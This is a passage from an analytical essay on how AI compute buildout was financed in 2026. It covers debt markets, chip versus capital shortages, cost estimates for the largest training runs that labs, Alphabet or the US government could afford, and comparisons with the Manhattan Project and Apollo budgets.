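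The volume of lending is harder to interpret. Parekh's chart shows AI debt issuance falling 80 percent, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. But a Goldman Sachs trader quoted by 龙 blamed part of the rise in long-term interest rates on enormous bond sales by AI companies in September. The chart and the trader may be counting different kinds of debt, so the fall is weak evidence that lenders were withdrawing.

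Ma gives several more direct signs from late October. A senior lender at a large European bank said the bank was nearing its limit on lending to the technology sector. The rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit to negative. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, after investors had committed about $11 billion.

Alphabet's and Amazon's shares dropped after their October results, and 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. When its share price falls, a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount of money.

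Even so, the largest companies kept raising money. According to Ma, SpaceX raised $40 billion in debt, Microsoft borrowed $25 billion, Oracle planned to raise $20 billion, and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares. Anthropic's record share sale came in November, after most of these warnings.

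Some of this fundraising may be a response to scarce capital. A committee of Meta's board said the company had enough money for its current needs, but that it would be prudent to raise more "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". If many companies reason this way, fundraising could stay high for a while even as money becomes harder to raise.

Bank of America's analysts thought capital remained ample for companies with good credit ratings and for projects whose suppliers guarantee the debt. Most of the evidence fits this view better than it fits a general shortage of money. Lenders demanded 15 percent from CoreWeave, but Microsoft was able to borrow $25 billion in the same market. Strong borrowers will need much more in 2027, however. Goldman expects the largest cloud companies to spend $1.2 trillion on capex against $1.1 trillion of operating cash flow,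 and to borrow more than $400 billion. They would borrow more than the $100 billion gap presumably because cash flow also has to cover dividends, share buybacks and older debts.

### Telling a shortage of chips from a shortage of money

Prices can help identify whether chips or money are holding back investment, but they can be ambiguous. Rising rental prices for chips suggest a shortage of chips, and rising borrowing costs suggest a shortage of finance. But if cloud companies can't borrow, they install fewer chips, and the rent on existing chips rises even though manufacturers have plenty to sell. Borrowing costs can also rise because customer demand is weak, since lenders charge more when they expect a project to earn less.

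Adding the market for new chips helps separate the three cases. Borrowing costs should also be measured as the extra interest paid above the rate on government bonds, so that a general rise in interest rates isn't mistaken for a problem with AI.

| What is scarce | Rent for chips in use | Price and waiting time for new chips | Extra interest above government bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or power | rises | rise | little change |
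| Finance | rises | fall | rises |
| Customers | falls | fall | rises |

The first row describes the spring of 2026 well. Rents for AI chips had risen about 30 percent, cloud companies had sold out of computing capacity, and lenders were providing tens of billions of dollars for Anthropic. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) also found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In July, Amazon expected to be unable to meet its customers' demand even after spending $220 billion.

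By autumn the signs were mixed. Interest rates for weaker borrowers had jumped, and in late November The Information reported unsold servers and falling rents, which points to a shortage of either finance or customers. A shortage of customers seems less likely, because Amazon's cloud sales grew 39 percent in the third quarter, the fastest in nearly five years, and Google's grew 103 percent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said demand from smaller cloud companies was very high but they lacked capital.

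Late-November rental prices are inconclusive because the B300 got cheaper while the older H100 got more expensive. One week of prices is too little evidence, and newer chips can get cheaper just because more of them have become available.

Different companies probably faced different limits. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, so supply limited at least that part of its spending. CoreWeave had orders but lacked cheap financing. If small cloud companies can't raise enough money, the largest ones could benefit because more chips would be left for them to buy.

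Epoch AI's 2024 study found that the chips and power for much larger training runs could probably exist by 2030, so money may well become the tighter limit before then. It could start to slow the growth of computing capacity in 2027. If capital spending rises to Goldman's figure of $1.2 trillion, 1.5 times the 2026 total, the amount of new capacity would grow about 2.0-fold to 2.2-fold with better chips, down from 2.5-fold. OpenAI and Anthropic would then need about half of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027 to keep quadrupling their own.

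## The largest run a lab, a technology company or a government could pay for at the end of 2026

With a tenth of its yearly compute spending, a leading lab could pay for a training run 6 to 11 times as large as Grok 4's, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known. A technology company that put a year's capital expenditure into one cluster could carry out a run 26 to 82 times as large as Grok 4's. The US government could pay for one 54 to 190 times as large if it spent 1 percent of GDP. These estimates do not account for whether the payer would want such a run or could find enough chips.

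### A lab that pays from its compute budget

By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute, according to You.

| Assumption | A tenth | A half |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending in a year | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Share for one run | 10 percent | 50 percent |
| Cost of the run | $4 billion | $20 billion |

A tenth of a year's compute spending is somewhat high by past practice, since GPT-4.5 took about 6 percent of OpenAI's total in 2024. Half is close to the physical limit. Anthropic uses less than a third of its compute to serve customers, so a $20 billion run would use all the rest for almost nine months and leave nothing for experiments.

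The lower figure may be close to right. Vladimir Nesov's guess for the large model that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 comes to $2 billion to $3 billion. In his reply to backslashN, he writes that he had expected 6×10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic before Anthropic's disclosure. That would have cost about $4 billion if 8-bit operations cost half as much as 16-bit ones.

A lab might also choose a smaller run than it could afford, for reasons other than money. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that labs adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Labs would cross a limit only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

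### A technology company that owns its chips

Alphabet is the best example because it has its own AI lab and designs its own chips.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Capital expenditure in 2026 | $200 billion |
| Equipment, lasting 4 years | $130 billion |
| Data centres, lasting 20 years | $70 billion |
| Length of the run | 6 months |
| Cost of the run | $18 billion |

The run uses up an eighth of the value of the equipment and a fortieth of the value of the buildings. Alphabet spreads the cost of equipment over six years in its accounts, which would lower the run's cost to about $13 billion. Either way, Alphabet would need most of the hardware in place before starting the run.

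*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will use $200 billion of hardware. Alphabet's capital spending in 2026 matches that figure, but it paid for many data centres rather than one machine.

### A government that spends 1 percent of GDP

Carey and Cotra both used 1 percent of GDP as the most a government or a very determined company would spend.

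| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of US GDP, spent on hardware | $300 billion |
| Life of the hardware | 4 years |
| Length of the run | 6 months |
| Cost of the run | $38 billion |

Chips lose value fastest when they are new. With the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues used, the run would cost about $45 billion.

### What the money buys

The earlier price of $140 million per 10^26 FLOP was based on H100s at $2 an hour. Current chips do roughly twice as much computation per dollar as those of mid-2024, so a lab with a good long-term contract might pay half that price, or $70 million per 10^26 FLOP.

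Anthropic's lease of Google's chips, at roughly $8.2 billion a year for a gigawatt, is consistent with this. If a gigawatt of these chips matches the computing power of 1.2 million H100s, the chips cost about $0.80 per H100-hour. Buildings and electricity would bring the total to about $1, half the $2 assumed before.

Owning hardware costs less than renting it because owners don't pay a rental company's profit. At $20,000 for computing capacity equivalent to one H100, spread over four years, the hardware for 10^26 FLOP costs about $40 million. For that amount of computing, the table uses $70 million for the lab and $40 million of hardware for the technology company and the government.

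| Payer | Cost of the run | FLOP at the H100 price | FLOP on current chips | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, a tenth of its compute | $4 billion | 2.9×10^27 | 5.7×10^27 | 6 to 11 |
| Lab, half of its compute | $20 billion | 1.4×10^28 | 2.9×10^28 | 29 to 57 |
| Alphabet | $18 billion | 1.3×10^28 | 4.1×10^28 | 26 to 82 |
| US government | $38 billion | 2.7×10^28 | 9.5×10^28 | 54 to 190 |

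At late-November rental prices, a lab's $4 billion would buy 2×10^27 FLOP, which is less than any of the figures above but four times what Grok 4 used.

Alphabet's $18 billion also understates what the company would give up. Its $130 billion of equipment has the computing power of about 6.5 million H100s, and at $2 an hour per H100, Alphabet could rent it out for $57 billion over six months. The price would fall if Alphabet rented out that much at once, but a model would still have to be worth much more than $18 billion to justify taking the chips away from customers.

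The run estimated for a government would strain the supply of chips, because it would require the equivalent of 15 million H100s, close to half of what chip makers probably sold worldwide in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter. At that rate, Broadcom would need almost two years to fill the order. An order that size would also raise chip prices, unless the government took over chips that companies had already ordered.

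### Epoch AI's estimate for a national project

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a US national project could complete a run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, twice the highest government figure in the table.

They assumed the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware. Chips would improve 1.3-fold a year, and the run would last 100 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of the chips' rated speed. This gives 1.2×10^29 FLOP. The result is higher than the 9.5×10^28 above mainly because the budget is 2.4 times as large and 8-bit arithmetic is faster, though the shorter run offsets part of the increase.

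Their other method projects Nvidia's sales and assumes the government takes over most of the resulting hardware in the US, equivalent to 27 million H100s. They estimate that this would allow a run of 3×10^29 FLOP, though their first method's assumptions would give about 1.9×10^29.

Power is the weak point in Berg and Ho's argument. They estimate that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027. But they appear to assume that a chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed also draws 40 percent of its full power. Real training clusters draw far more than that. Meta's Llama 3.1 run drew 1.7 kilowatts per chip, which is more than Berg and Ho's figure for a chip at full power. Without the 40 percent factor, the project needs about 18 gigawatts, twice the planned gas capacity. A government could still find that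 much power by spreading the run over several regions, but it would no longer be easy.

If the US still has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, private investment had probably filled its data centres with the equivalent of more than 30 million H100s by the end of 2026, a year before Berg and Ho's national project would have had 27 million. A government that wanted a huge run quickly could therefore do more by taking over existing chips than by buying new ones. Berg and Ho thought that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, bringing larger runs forward by about a year. It would also take the chips away from every company using them.

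### What Manhattan and Apollo cost

Forecasters justify the 1 percent figure by pointing to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, but they disagree about what those cost.

Lohn and Musser mistakenly put Apollo's cost at 2.2 percent of GDP a year. In their source, a report for Congress by Stine, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), 2.2 percent is Apollo's share of federal spending in its peak year. Its share of GDP was 0.4 percent. With the right number, their comparison would have put a year of Apollo at about $80 billion, not $450 billion, and their trendline would have passed it in February 2024 instead of October.

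The next table takes its figures from Stine, except for the last column, which divides the total by GDP in 1945, 1966 and 2008.

| Programme | Peak year, share of federal spending | Peak year, share of GDP | Total cost | Total as a share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, 1942–1946 | 1.0 percent | 0.4 percent | $2.2 billion | 1.0 percent |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | 2.2 percent | 0.4 percent | $19.4 billion | 2.4 percent |
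| Energy research, 1974–2008 | 0.5 percent | 0.1 percent | $118 billion (2008 dollars) | 0.8 percent |

Berg and Ho's figure of 0.8 percent of GDP for the Apollo years covers all of NASA. The agency devoted two thirds of its $5 billion budget for 1966 to crewed flight, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *SCB Centennial Poster 1960s*. That is 0.4 percent of that year's GDP, which agrees with Stine. An article in Lawfare also gives 0.4 percent for both programmes but treats it as their annual cost, whereas Apollo averaged less than 0.2 percent a year over 14 years.

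The cost of the lunar programme also depends on which projects are counted. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, includes related work such as Project Gemini and gets $28 billion. The same share of GDP in 2020, about 3.4 percent, would have been $717 billion.

One percent of GDP is two and a half times what the Manhattan Project or Apollo took in its most expensive year, but it equals the Manhattan Project's total cost and is less than half of Apollo's. The total is the fairer comparison for a single purchase of hardware that lasts four years, so 1 percent is reasonable. For spending that has to continue every year, the precedent is the most expensive year's 0.4 percent, or about $120 billion. A six-month run on hardware bought with one year's spending at that level would cost $15 billion and reach 1.1×10^28 to 3.8×10^28 FLOP, about the same as Alphabet's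 run.

These projects look much smaller when their costs are adjusted only for inflation and not for the growth of the economy. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* puts the Manhattan Project at $36 billion in today's money, compared with nearly $1.6 trillion that investors have put into AI since 2013. The US economy was far smaller in 1945, so a project that took the same share of GDP today would cost about $300 billion.

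### Whether state projects are the right comparison

The Manhattan Project and Apollo earned no revenue, whereas AI companies expect to earn a lot. Stine makes a similar distinction between those programmes and energy research. The government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon landings, but new energy technology had to succeed in the market. Federal spending on energy technology peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal effort of the 1980s, backed large projects that industry thought too risky. It closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen.

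Past state projects don't set an upper limit on spending for a commercial model, because investors will pay far more than taxpayers did if they expect the money back. The largest technology companies' AI investment in 2026, at about 2.5 percent of US GDP, is already six times the peak share spent on either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program.

But a government under threat can be less careful about cost. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was $148 million, about a fifteenth of its final cost. According to Stine, congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check" in 1944 while knowing almost nothing about the project. A president who believed that a rival was about to build a decisive AI system might get funding on similar terms.

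Funding for all three programmes rose quickly and then fell quickly. An AI project funded the same way might pay for one or two enormous runs, but it couldn't keep training compute growing for a decade.

### Proposals for public projects

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for deeper government involvement mainly on security grounds, saying the leading private labs are badly exposed to Chinese espionage. Security concerns could justify government spending that would never earn a commercial return, but the government could also respond by protecting the labs and leaving investors to pay for the chips.

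Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the US, its allies and private companies carry out the largest runs in a joint project, starting with a pilot and investing more if it went well. Belfield expected a run of 2×10^29 FLOP in 2030 to need hundreds of billions of dollars in total, and thought that no start-up could raise that much. Anthropic, founded in 2021, raised $117.6 billion in November 2026 alone. That weakens the financial case for a public project, though Belfield also had other reasons, including safety and legitimacy.

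*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls for a coalition of democracies to build AI infrastructure, but advises governments not to spend scarce public money on a lucrative industry. In the paper's financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Faster permits and grid connections would therefore help more than most subsidies and cost governments much less. If governments follow this advice, they will enable private companies to pay for larger runs but won't pay for any themselves.

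### Nesov's soft limit of $100 billion a year

In a comment on Heninger's *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (2025), Vladimir Nesov estimated a soft limit of about $100 billion a year on what one AI company could earn if its models didn't improve much. A company might reach that by making money from its free users or by selling assistants to highly paid professionals. He also considered whether one company could reach $250 billion to $500 billion, which he thought would pay for a training system of 10 to 20 gigawatts.

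By the same ratio, $100 billion a year would pay for about 4 gigawatts. With current chips, a system of that size could do 3×10^28 FLOP in six months, about 60 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Neither leading lab had reached the limit by late 2026. Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year and OpenAI's at over $40 billion, and each was spending $40 billion to $50 billion a year on compute.

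Anthropic, though, is planning for revenue above Nesov's limit of $100 billion a year. Its contracts commit it to paying an average of about $117 billion a year for compute from October 2027 through 2030. If compute continues to take a little under 60% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic will need revenue of about $200 billion a year, twice the limit. Nesov's estimate applied only if models didn't improve much. They have improved a lot since, so revenue now looks likely to reach $100 billion in 2027 or 2028 and keep growing.

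Investors' money could let a lab spend past the limit for a while. Heninger found that the total capital Anthropic had received was growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would have risen from about $30 billion in September 2025 to $240 billion in spring 2027. Anthropic already held about that much in cash and short-term investments in November 2026, because it had sold shares on the stock market. Heninger warned that three leading labs would together absorb more than 60 percent of US venture capital by July 2027. Heninger puts the money in the stock market at $62 trillion, compared with $1.2 trillion for venture capital.

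### Who else could pay

A rich country could easily afford to match the largest known training run, Grok 4, which used 5×10^26 FLOP. Doing that much computation in six months would take the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, which cost roughly $1.6 billion. Britain, Germany, Japan or Saudi Arabia could pay for that from an ordinary budget. Most of the year's Claude models used less than a fifth as much compute as Grok 4.

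Keeping up with the leading labs costs more than paying for a single run, because the labs also spend on experiments, staff and the next model. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that small and middle powers cannot train models at the leaders' pace. The GDP figures support this conclusion. At 0.4 percent of GDP, Germany could spend about $20 billion a year and Britain about $16 billion, while Anthropic alone spends $40 billion on compute.

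China and the European Union, with economies of roughly $20 trillion each, could spend about $80 billion a year on the same terms. The EU has the money but has been slow to build. By June 2025, its plan for AI "gigafactories" had drawn 76 expressions of interest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a year later, construction had not begun on any of them. The EU had less than 5 percent of the world's AI compute.

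China has shown more willingness to spend. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* reports that the state-owned Bank of China committed $140 billion to AI infrastructure. Chips limit training runs there more than money does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, or about 105,000 H100 equivalents. The site could still match Grok 4's compute in under five months, if Huawei's chips can sustain the same useful speed. But the largest run a US lab could buy with a tenth of its budget would take more than two years at Horinger, even by the lower estimate.

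The Gulf states have large sovereign wealth funds and can build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major data centre takes about 22 months to build in the United Arab Emirates, compared with 24 in the US and 42 in Germany. They rank the UAE first for data-centre returns, though they estimate that a prolonged war in the region would drop it to sixth. A Gulf fund could easily pay for a $4 billion run, but the run would depend on American chips, which the US government could refuse to license.
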